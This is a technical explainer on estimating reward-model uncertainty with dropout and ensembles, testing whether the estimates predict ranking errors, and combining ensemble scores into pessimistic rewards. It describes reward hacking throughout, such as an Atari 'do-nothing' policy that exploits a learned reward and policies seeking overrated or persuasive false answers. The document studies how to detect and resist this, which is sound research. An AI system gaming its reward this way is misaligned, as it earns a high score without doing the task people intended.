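There is no standard dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.005 and 0.05 for small networks of 50 units, 0.1 and 0.2 for larger ones, and 0.5 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. *RewardUQ* tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and selected 0.1 for four base models and 0.05 for two. Since 0.1 was the highest rate tried, a higher one might have done better. The best test of a rate is whether the resulting spread predicts ranking errors on held-out pairs. A wide spread alone proves little, because raising the rate automatically widens the spread.

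The estimate of the spread gets more precise with more passes, just as it does with more ensemble members. If the dropout scores are normally distributed, the relative standard error of their standard deviation over T passes is about 1/√(2(T − 1)). The table applies this formula to the linear head above, whose scores have a true standard deviation of 0.33.

| Passes (T) | Sampling error of the mean score | Relative error of the spread |
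|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 7% |

Getting the relative error of the spread down to 10% takes about 51 passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean.

The normal approximation understates the sampling error when a few units dominate the score. In the three-unit example, four passes at a dropout rate of 0.02 have a 78% chance of dropping nothing, which would give a spread of zero. At the same rate, a real head drops about 82 of its 4,096 inputs on each pass, so its scores vary more smoothly unless a handful of contributions are much larger than the rest. If the only dropout is before a linear head, the developer can avoid sampling error by using the formula to compute the variance from one pass with dropout off.

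### The variant for models trained with DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical relation between a policy and the reward that the policy would be optimal for under a KL penalty:

implicit reward = β × log(π(response) / π₀(response)) + β × log Z

Here π is the trained model's probability of the response given the prompt, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of a response rises from −55 under the starting model to −40 under the trained one, its implicit reward is 1.5 plus the constant.

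In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) added a dropout layer with a rate of 0.05 near the output of such a model to help decide which responses to send for labeling. They also considered ensembles and epistemic networks. An epistemic network takes a random number as an extra input, and its uncertainty is measured by how much the output changes with that number. In early tests, dropout performed about as well as epistemic networks, and they chose it because it used less memory.

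Their uncertainty measure adds up the variance of every token's log-probability. If each token has a variance of 0.01, a 100-token response has a total of 1 and a 400-token response has a total of 4, so the measure can mark an answer as uncertain just because it is long. The sum also doesn't account for correlation between the tokens' log-probabilities.

*RewardUQ* applies dropout directly before the output layer, during both DPO training and scoring. To score a response, it draws 20 dropout masks, computes the implicit reward of the whole response under each, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the 20 rewards. The starting model runs without dropout.

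In this variant, the averaged reward does not equal the raw one, even though the output layer is linear. Dropout leaves the layer's average outputs unchanged, but converting them to log-probabilities subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and noise raises that term on average. Each token's average log-probability is therefore at or below its value without dropout. The starting model has no such shift, so averaging tends to lower the implicit reward, and the reduction can add up over a long response.

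### Cost compared with an ensemble

MC dropout across the whole network needs memory for only one reward model, but it takes T full passes per response. With 20 passes, it uses about four times as much computation as scoring with five separate copies. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, so they can take no longer than a single pass. This requires spare hardware, and during reinforcement learning, large batches of responses often keep the hardware busy already.

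Dropout just before a linear head takes much less computation, because the base runs once and only the head repeats. The DPO variant also runs its base once, but its output layer produces a value for every token in the vocabulary. With 2,560 inputs and a vocabulary of 150,000, that layer has 384 million weights. Applying it 20 times takes about 7.7 billion multiplications per token, almost twice as many as a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* limited this variant to models of at most 4 billion parameters because of its computational demands.

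Dropout avoids the short training that an ensemble of linear heads on a shared base needs for its extra heads. It saves almost no compute when scoring, because both methods run the base only once.

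## Testing whether the uncertainty estimate predicts error

Before training a policy, developers can use held-out preference pairs to check whether the spread is wide where the scores are wrong. This takes a small fraction of the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Three common measures are calibration, the share of confident rankings that are wrong, and the rank correlation between spread and error. A reward model can be well calibrated even if its uncertainty estimates don't identify which of its rankings are wrong.

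### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. When it predicts a 70% chance that raters prefer the first response, they should do so in about 70% of such cases. The usual measure sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability and computes

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|.

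Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so the first response is the preferred one 100% of the time in every bin. Even a perfectly calibrated model then looks badly calibrated. *RewardUQ* avoids this by including every pair in both orders.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 70% chance that raters will prefer the first response in each of 100 pairs, and they prefer it in 70 of them. Its calibration error is zero. But the true chance could be 100% for half of the pairs and 40% for the other half, which also averages 70%. The model would then rank the second half wrongly while giving those pairs the same probability as the ones it ranks correctly. If the members of an ensemble disagreed only about the wrongly ranked pairs, their spread would reveal the errors, and the calibration error of their average prediction could still be zero.

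*RewardUQ* also checks the calibration of a range around each score:

range = mean score ± β × spread,

where β sets the width. The ranges of two responses imply a highest and a lowest plausible probability that raters prefer the first one. The resulting bound error counts only how far the observed frequencies fall outside these limits, so a method can achieve a perfect result by making every range enormous.

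### Confident errors

*RewardUQ* counts a ranking as confident only if the ranges of the two responses do not overlap, which catches ranges that are too wide to be useful. With β = 2, a response with a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 0.3 has a range of 1.4 to 2.6. If the other response has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.1, its range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the ranking is confident. If its spread were 0.4, its range would be 0.2 to 1.8, and the ranking would not be confident because the ranges overlap.

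This check can give the wrong result when a member's scores for both responses shift by the same amount, because the shift widens both ranges but leaves the margin unchanged. Banerjee and colleagues measured ten linear heads and found that such shifts made up most of the variance among them. Using the spread of the margin avoids the problem.

*RewardUQ* combines accuracy and confidence in one ranking score:

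ranking score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong rankings, and CT and CF are how many of each are confident. With α = 0, only the shares of confident rankings count. Higher values of α give more weight to accuracy. The study used α = 0.2.

Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident about 400 of the correct rankings and 40 of the wrong ones. Its ranking score is 400/840 − 40/360, or about 0.37. If we set every spread to zero, all 1,000 rankings become confident and the score rises to 800/840 − 200/360, or about 0.40. The score rises even though the original spread separated correct from wrong rankings quite well, marking 50% of the correct ones as confident but only 20% of the wrong ones. With α = 0, the original spread does better, scoring 0.30 compared with 0 for zero spread. Anyone using this measure should therefore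 also compute it for the raw score with zero spread.

### Rank correlation, and a test on summaries

Rank correlation compares the order of the response pairs by spread with their order by error, so it needs no cutoff for confidence. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical. The error is hard to measure from a single rater's label, because even if a model correctly predicts that 60% of raters would prefer the first response, a single rater will contradict its ranking 40% of the time.

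In 2022, Gleave and Irving replaced human raters with an oracle, a reward model that supplied the labels, so that they would know the true probability behind each one. They trained the oracle on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries, then trained ensembles on a subset of the data with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and spread as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

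The models were small by current standards, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The members of each ensemble shared one pretrained base and, in most tests, were trained on resampled comparisons. Reward models trained on the full human dataset agreed with raters on 61% to 65% of test pairs of Reddit summaries. The models' probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

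The spread was much less informative. Its rank correlation with error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. Under a normal approximation, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with the wider spread has the larger error about 62% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 gives 58%, and guessing gives 50%.

Gleave and Irving extrapolated that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, which looks optimistic. Under the approximation used earlier for small ensembles, a standard deviation estimated from 42 members has a typical error of only about 11%, so adding members would remove little more noise. If the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.36 because noise fell, it would probably level off not far above 0.36.

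They had begun with a practical use of uncertainty, choosing which comparisons people should label. In this experiment, a 417-million-parameter model repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and received the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They compared four ways of choosing:

- Random selection.
- The comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- The comparison with the largest variance in the members' probabilities.
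- Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and then the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five random seeds, none of the other methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. The same was true with 1,024 labels, and on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

This result alone does not show that the spread was a poor estimate of uncertainty, because all the comparisons might have been about equally informative, or the selection rules might have made bad use of a good estimate. The weak correlation in the oracle test makes a poor estimate the more likely explanation. But Gleave and Irving studied only one fairly narrow task, where random selection may be hard to beat, and the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs of summaries. New pairs designed to be informative might have helped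 more.

They suspected that the members were too similar because fine-tuning keeps each one close to the pretrained model they share, which is also why it needs little data. They offered this as a conjecture and did not test it with separately pretrained members. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that such members disagree more, which fits the conjecture but does not show that their disagreement correlates more strongly with error.

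Gleave and Irving measured the correlation on ordinary summaries from existing datasets and did not train any policies. The spread could predict error better or worse on the unusual responses that a policy finds when it optimizes a reward.

### Four methods on newer models

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, tested larger and more recent models. It compared an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen base, an ensemble of eight LoRA members, dropout with 20 masks on a model trained with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. The base models were generic Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The largest models in the LoRA and dropout tests had 4 billion parameters.

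They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 training pairs. They discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 and, from the rest, kept the one with the highest ranking score. They ran the final test on RewardBench and repeated it after training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model had a larger effect than the choice of method, and both methods benefited greatly from starting with a Skywork model. Skywork models improved overall accuracy as well as the share of confident correct rankings, so part of their advantage came from better reward scores, which would also help a single reward model with no uncertainty estimate.

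Larger models had better ranking scores, but the gains shrank with size. Confident correct rankings increased faster than confident errors decreased, and *RewardUQ* attributes the shrinking gains to overconfidence in larger models. The methods differed little in calibration. Calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04, although the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter base model.

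The comparison also depends on how wide the ranges are. The researchers set β to 2 for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Changing β changes which rankings count as confident, even though the order of the spreads stays the same. A fairer comparison would adjust β so every method is confident about the same share of pairs, then count the errors among those pairs.

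None of the four methods was a plain reward model with zero spread, so the study does not show whether any of them would have beaten the raw score on the study's measure. The study also did not train a policy, so its conclusions apply only to ranking and error prediction on fixed pairs.

### Exposing a policy that does nothing

Research on games provides a test closer to overoptimization. Brown and colleagues trained reward networks for five Atari games on 12 ranked demonstrations per game. In most of these games, better play keeps the game going longer, so a learned reward may add a small positive amount at every time step. A policy that does nothing can then earn a large total reward if it stays alive. In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy lasted until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps and had a true score of zero.

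For the dropout version, they trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 on the last layer, then drew 50 masks and computed each policy's predicted total reward over 100 games under every mask. If the spread is useful, the do-nothing policy should have a low 5th percentile even if its mean is high. The table compares the do-nothing policy with the best of four policies partly trained on the true game score.

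| Game | Trained policy, mean | Trained policy, 5th percentile | Do-nothing policy, mean | Do-nothing policy, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.5 | 11.0 | 171.2 | −3,385.7 |
| Breakout | 56.0 | 28.5 | 6,050.7 | 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | 663.3 | 422.3 | 1,084.1 | 849.8 |
| Seaquest | 279.6 | 214.2 | 16,211.1 | 10,478.5 |
| Space Invaders | 28.9 | 15.6 | 8.4 | −8.6 |

Dropout worked as hoped in Beam Rider, where doing nothing had a higher mean than playing but a far lower 5th percentile. In Space Invaders, the spread was not needed because a player who does nothing soon dies, so the mean for doing nothing was already low. In the other three games, even the 5th percentile was much higher for doing nothing than for playing.

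The formula for dropout before a linear head suggests why. If a policy repeats the same scene for 50 times as long, every unit's contribution to the total reward grows by a factor of 50, and so do the mean, standard deviation and 5th percentile. If the 5th percentile starts out positive, a longer exploit therefore scores higher even on that measure. The Seaquest results fit this pattern. The do-nothing policy's mean was 58 times as high as the trained policy's, but its 5th percentile was 65% of its mean, compared with 77% for the trained policy.

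An ensemble of five networks gave the do-nothing policy the lowest mean prediction in all five games, so the mean alone was enough to identify it. The ensemble's spread was less helpful for judging the other policies. In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile was −120 for the weakest of the partly trained policies and −304 for the strongest. It fell to −2,295 for a policy whose true score was more than twice that of the strongest partly trained one. The better policies behaved less like the demonstrations, and the spread made them look riskier even though the difference was an improvement.

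Brown and colleagues' main method, which samples the last layer's weights from their posterior, failed to flag the do-nothing policy in Seaquest as an exploit. It gave that policy a 5th percentile of 842.5, compared with about 25 for the best trained policies. The researchers corrected the error by adding a single demonstration of doing nothing and ranking it below the others, which lowered the policy's 5th percentile to −578.2.

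A policy trained on the dropout reward performed better than one trained on the ensemble reward in Beam Rider, but worse in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders. Both policies scored zero in Seaquest.

### Choosing comparisons in control tasks

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used uncertainty only to choose which pairs of recorded behavior to label, not to lower any reward. Its ensembles had seven networks by default, and its dropout estimates used 30 passes. It measured disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks or passes that prefer one behavior to the other. The researchers retrained the reward model after each round of labeling, then trained a policy on the final model's rewards.

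The table shows final policy quality on the five main tasks, averaged over three seeds. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Random choice | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
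| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random choice in four of the five main tasks, and dropout disagreement did so in only one. Across all 16 tasks in the study, ensembles beat random choice in 14 and dropout did so in four. But the researchers chose the five main tasks because replacing the true reward with a constant made the policy clearly worse there. In most of the other 11, a constant worked about as well as the true reward, so good results there are weak evidence about the reward model.

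Three seeds is a small sample. The comparison between methods also depended on the algorithm used to train the policy. The results above come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with better outcomes. With conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions absent from the data, dropout did better than ensembles.

The networks in this study started from random weights, as did those in the early Atari and robot experiments where ensembles often reduced the need for labels. Gleave and Irving found no such benefit when they fine-tuned the ensemble members from a shared language model. This contrast fits their conjecture, but the studies also differ in tasks, data and network size.

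### The raw score and margin as baselines

A single reward model provides some information about its own reliability. If the probability implied by the margin between two raw scores is well calibrated, rankings with a 55% probability are wrong 45% of the time, and those with a 95% probability are wrong only 5% of the time. Small margins therefore predict disagreement with raters without any extra computation. The spread of scores across ensemble members or dropout samples is worth computing only if it helps identify errors that the margin does not.

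Gleave and Irving tested both signals as ways to choose which comparisons to label. Neither choosing predictions near 50% (a small margin) nor choosing those with high variance (disagreement between ensemble members) beat random choice. They suspected that predictions near 50% often came from comparisons on which raters were split, so another label taught the model little. This matters less when deciding whether to trust a ranking, because the ranking can be wrong either because raters are split or because the model hasn't learned the comparison.

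The margin can also make a spread look more informative than it is. If p is the predicted probability, then for small differences,

spread of the probability ≈ p(1 − p) × spread of the margin

KL error ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × (error in the margin)².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. Pairs near 50% therefore tend to have both a wider spread and a larger error, even if disagreement about the margin is unrelated to the error. Some of the correlation of 0.36 may come from this effect. To rule it out, a developer can measure the spread of the margin and compare only pairs with similar margins.

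The raw score can also help a system decide when not to answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backs its answers with quotations from web pages. It writes several answers to each question, and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. If that score is below a chosen threshold, the system declines to answer.

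Human raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to be good on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined about a third of the questions, these shares rose to 90% and 80% of the remaining answers. For every 100 factual questions, the declined third contained about 13 of the 20 bad answers and about 20 of the 80 good ones. If the system had declined a third of the questions at random, they would have contained about 7 of the bad answers.

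Preference training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, which can make a single threshold for all questions unreliable. But Menick and colleagues also trained their reward model to classify whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation, which may have helped put different questions on a common scale. The score still reflects what raters could check, and the researchers warn that a claim can be false even when a quotation supports it.

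The same procedure can compare a spread with the raw score or margin. For preference pairs, a developer can measure accuracy after removing the third with the smallest margins, then measure it again after removing the third with the widest spreads from the full set. The signal that leaves higher accuracy on the remaining pairs is the better predictor of errors on that data. Combining both signals in a simple classifier shows whether the spread adds information beyond the margin.

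These comparisons should include responses selected for their high scores, such as the winners of best-of-n sampling. A threshold on the raw score rejects only low-scoring responses, so it misses bad responses with inflated scores. The margin usually misses them too, because an inflated score tends to produce a large margin over other responses. The spread could flag these responses if the members disagree about them, but ordinary preference pairs may contain too few such responses to show whether they do.

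## Turning disagreement into a training reward

An optimizer needs one score for each response, but an ensemble of five reward models gives five. The developer has to choose a rule for combining them, and even if the spread of the scores predicts errors well, it helps only if the rule uses it well.

The table shows how five ensemble members score three responses to the same prompt on a common scale. Response C is bad, but all five members overrate it.

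| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.025 |
| B | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| C | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.025 |

A developer who had trained only member 1 would push the policy towards B, but one who had trained only member 4 would push it away.

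### What each rule assumes

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The rules give these rewards:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
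| Median | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score (worst case) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.10 | 3.99 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.84 | 0.83 | 3.84 |

The mean and the median rank B above A, and the other three rules rank A above B. All five rank C first, because the members agree about it.

The mean of the members' scores works well when their errors differ and partly cancel. If one of five members overrates a response by 5 points, the mean rises by only 1 point. But a policy can still gain that point, so Coste and colleagues do not call the mean conservative.

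Using the median assumes that most members are roughly right. If member 1 gave B a score of 45 instead of 4.5, the mean would jump to 10.6 and the median would stay at 2.5. The median is just as insensitive to low outliers, so if two of five members correctly give a bad response a very low score, the median still comes from the other three.

Worst-case aggregation protects against overrating a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. It has no settings to tune, but a single member that underrates a good response is enough to lower the reward. Adding members also tends to lower the reward. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the lowest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true value with three members, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten.

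The variance penalty lets the developer choose how cautious to be:

reward = mean − λ × variance.

In the example, A overtakes B once λ exceeds about 0.18. Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best in best-of-n sampling, although many other values worked well. A value of λ that suits one reward model may not suit another, because rescaling the scores changes the variance by the square of the scaling factor. If we divide every score in the example by 5, a λ of 0.5 puts B ahead again, at 0.44 to A's 0.40. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem, because rescaling changes the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor.

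A single reward model can also provide this kind of penalty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes one that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. During training, the method computes each response's uncertainty by comparing its outputs with those for other recent responses, then subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the mean.

Worst-case aggregation also works without a separate reward model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies with a variant of DPO, each on a different part of the preference data. They correct for each policy's arbitrary prompt-dependent constant, then make the final probability of a response proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it.

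Suppose three policies give one response corrected probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.01, and another response 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09. The second response is then nine times as likely as the first, although the first policy alone would produce it only half as often. To sample from this distribution, the system draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest of the three values divided by that policy's value. If it draws from the first policy, it accepts the first response 5% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Sampling therefore takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree.

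Barla and colleagues also support pessimism with a proof. When the set of prompts and responses is finite, their method competes with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover all the policies it might choose.

### Averaging the members' weights

Another option is to merge the reward models themselves. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed this in *WARM* (weight averaged reward models, 2024). They fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights to produce a single model, which needs one forward pass per response and no more memory than one member. They aimed to make the reward more robust to inconsistent preference labels and to the unfamiliar responses that reinforcement learning produces.

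If the members are linear heads on the same frozen base, averaging their weights gives exactly the mean score, so A, B and C would get 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. If the members differ in deeper layers, the merged model's scores can differ from the mean, and averaging could in principle ruin the network. Suppose the first hidden unit in one network detects politeness and the second detects factual detail, while another network has them in the opposite order. After averaging, each unit would respond to a mix of politeness and factual detail.

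A shared starting point makes such mismatches less likely. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reports that interpolating between the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually produces a network that still works. Its experiments merged policies trained on different rewards, for tasks involving text, images and simulated movement. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues found most diverse are poor candidates for weight averaging because their members were pretrained separately.

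The merged model gives only one score, so the developer can no longer see that the members disagreed about B. Weight averaging is a reasonable way to approximate the mean score with less compute, but it cannot supply a penalty for disagreement.

### A formula that links the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. It represents a response's reward as a probability distribution p. For an ensemble of K members, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K.

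They then imagine an opponent who can replace p with a different distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible. Moving away from p costs the opponent β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q, p)].

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives the opponent's best choice,

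Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E[e^(−r/β)]

and E is the average under p. This choice shifts probability towards low rewards. It also implies log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C, so the opponent's cost is

β × KL(Q, p) = −(average reward under Q) − β log C.

Adding the average reward under Q cancels the first term and leaves

pessimistic reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

For response B with β = 1, the opponent puts 51% of the probability on member 4's score of 0.7, 38% on member 2's score of 1.0, and only 1% on member 1's score of 4.5. This lowers the average to 1.08, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.55 gives a pessimistic reward of 1.63. The pessimistic reward for A is 1.99, because the members' scores are so close together that the opponent can lower the reward only slightly.

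A series expansion shows how the formula behaves when β is large:

pessimistic reward = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

Every term after the mean shrinks towards zero as β grows, so the pessimistic reward tends to the mean. For small β, we can take the lowest score out of the average:

pessimistic reward = lowest score − β log(average of e^(−(score − lowest score)/β)).

The average inside the logarithm is between 1/K and 1, so the pessimistic reward is at most β log K above the lowest score, and it tends to the lowest score as β approaches zero.

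If p is a normal distribution, E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−mean/β + variance/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives exactly

pessimistic reward = mean − variance/(2β),

which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The table compares this normal formula with the exact one, which uses the five scores directly.

| β | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
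| 10 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.86 | −11.48 |

Under the exact formula, A overtakes B when β falls below about 2. The normal formula agrees closely at β = 10, but when β is below about 0.78 it gives B a value lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to infer from a few scores. The exact formula, by contrast, tends to come out too high with few members, since it cannot go below the lowest score in the sample.

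The derivation assumes an opponent from the start, so it does not prove that a developer should be pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues also derive a reward without an opponent, by averaging over the uncertainty in a Bayesian model of KL-penalized training. This gives β log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean, so disagreement raises the reward. With β = 1, B gets 3.41 instead of 1.63. The reason to prefer the pessimistic version is that the policy is expected to seek out overrated responses. The paper illustrates its formula with a made-up ensemble of ten members but reports no training experiments, so it offers no evidence that the formula trains better policies than a hand-tuned penalty.

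### Using the KL coefficient as the penalty setting

Hahami and colleagues set the opponent's β equal to the KL penalty coefficient, so a developer who has already chosen that coefficient has no λ left to tune. When the KL penalty is weak, the policy can move further into unfamiliar responses, and the uncertainty penalty grows. When the KL penalty is strong, the rule approaches the plain mean.

The shared β also lets us compare the rewards through the policies they produce. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1, the five members would multiply the probability of B by 90, 2.7, 45, 2.0 and 12 before rescaling. The mean reward uses the geometric mean of these multipliers, 12.2, while the pessimistic reward uses their harmonic mean, 5.1, which depends mostly on the smallest multipliers.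 For A, both averages are about 7.4. If A and B start out equally likely, training on the mean reward makes B about 1.6 times as likely as A, while training on the pessimistic reward makes A about 1.4 times as likely as B.

The derivation doesn't require the two coefficients to be equal. Hahami and colleagues set them equal "for simplicity" and note that the opponent's coefficient could be any multiple of the KL coefficient.

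The choice matters because KL coefficients are often far below 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used 0.04. If the opponent's coefficient is also 0.04, the exact pessimistic reward with five members is at most 0.06 points above the lowest score, so the rule is almost the same as worst-case aggregation. The normal formula implies a λ of 12.5, which gives B a reward of −32.4. The more moderate λ of 0.5 would require an opponent's coefficient 25 times the KL coefficient.

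### When a penalty does nothing

GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses, so a penalty applied equally to the whole group lowers the average by the same amount and cancels out.

Suppose a prompt concerns a subject missing from the preference data, and the ensemble members disagree equally about every response, with a variance of 2.8 each time. With a λ of 0.5, the penalty subtracts 1.4 points from every reward, so the policy receives exactly the same training signal as it would without the penalty, even though none of the scores are very reliable.

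Subtracting the same uncertainty penalty from every response to a prompt has no effect in GRPO, because normalizing the rewards within the group removes it. To reduce learning from an uncertain prompt, the developer has to shrink the training signal after normalization or leave the prompt out. An equal penalty also has no effect in best-of-n, because it doesn't change which response has the highest reward. In PPO, it has an effect at first, but the effect fades as the value function adjusts to it.

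Differences in variance within the group do change the signal. If A, B and C form a group of three, GRPO trains on these values:

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.98 | −0.39 | 1.37 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.31 | −1.04 | 1.35 |
| Mean − 12.5 × variance | 0.65 | −1.41 | 0.77 |

With λ = 0.5, the policy moves away from B more strongly than from A, the reverse of their order under the mean. The signal in favor of C hardly changes.

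The cancellation does not remove the arbitrary constants that preference training leaves in each member's scores. Suppose the five members add −4, 3, −3, 4 and 0 to all their scores for this prompt. Each member's ranking and the mean scores stay the same. But the variance rises to 13.3 for A and only 3.5 for B, because B's original deviations offset the constants. With λ = 0.5, A now gets −4.7 and B gets 0.8. GRPO cannot correct this error because it differs between the responses, so the developer must still put the members on a common scale before computing a penalty.

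GRPO also changes how the penalty weight λ relates to the KL coefficient β. It applies the KL penalty in the loss, separately from the reward, so dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation doesn't rescale the KL penalty. In units of the original reward, the effective KL coefficient is roughly β times that standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt, so a fixed λ of 1/(2β) no longer matches it exactly.

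### When a penalty does harm

Members can disagree about B because it exploits a flaw in some of them, or because it is a good answer of a kind raters rarely saw. The five scores can be identical in both cases, so a penalty for disagreement trains the policy away from B either way. It can discourage an elegant but unfamiliar proof along with a persuasive false one. In the Atari tests by Brown and colleagues, the ensemble's lower estimates similarly made better play look riskier because that play was less like the demonstrations.

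A penalty can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues' formula for independent noise puts the best estimate between the score and the average quality of responses. For an uncertain response with a below-average score, that estimate is higher than the score, but a penalty lowers the score.

A large λ creates another problem, because the uncertainty penalty can outweigh differences in quality. In the last row of the GRPO table, the gap between A and C is only 0.12, compared with 2.35 under the mean. The policy learns to avoid B but hardly learns which of the other two responses has the higher score. Here that happens to weaken the push towards a bad response, but if C's scores were accurate, the policy would lose most of the useful signal. Worst-case aggregation avoids this problem in the example by keeping a gap of 2 points between A and C.

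Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use the variance to limit how far the policy moves. They multiply the KL charge for each response by the variance of its score:

reward = mean − variance × log(π(response) / π₀(response)),

where π is the policy's probability of the response and π₀ is the starting model's. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so there is no charge. If the policy doubles the probability of B, the charge is 1.94 points, compared with 0.02 for doubling the probability of A. Disagreement alone does not give B a lower reward than its mean until the policy starts to favor it.

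Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simulated choice among three options, where the worst option has the noisiest score. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, ignoring the variance produced a policy that was worse than random choice 39% of the time. Accounting for the variance reduced this to 0.15%. The simulated errors were independent, averaged zero and had a known variance, which favors any method based on spread. Banerjee and colleagues also note that the more cautious policy can get less reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

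Filtering is another alternative that *RewardUQ* found in earlier work. If the developer drops B from the batch, the policy learns from A and C without any direct push towards or away from B. The developer can also drop whole prompts, including those where all the responses would get the same penalty and GRPO would cancel it. But the policy learns nothing from the discarded responses, some of which may be good. If the budget allows, the developer can instead send them to human raters or a stronger AI judge, which can tell an original answer from an exploit in cases where the spread doesn't distinguish them.

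## What happened when policies were trained on ensemble rewards

Policies trained on the average score of several reward models have usually outperformed those trained on one reward model of the same size. The evidence that penalizing disagreement improves on the plain average is weaker. One study found a clear gain in reinforcement learning, two found little or no difference, and a more recent one found the penalty hardly better than a single raw score.

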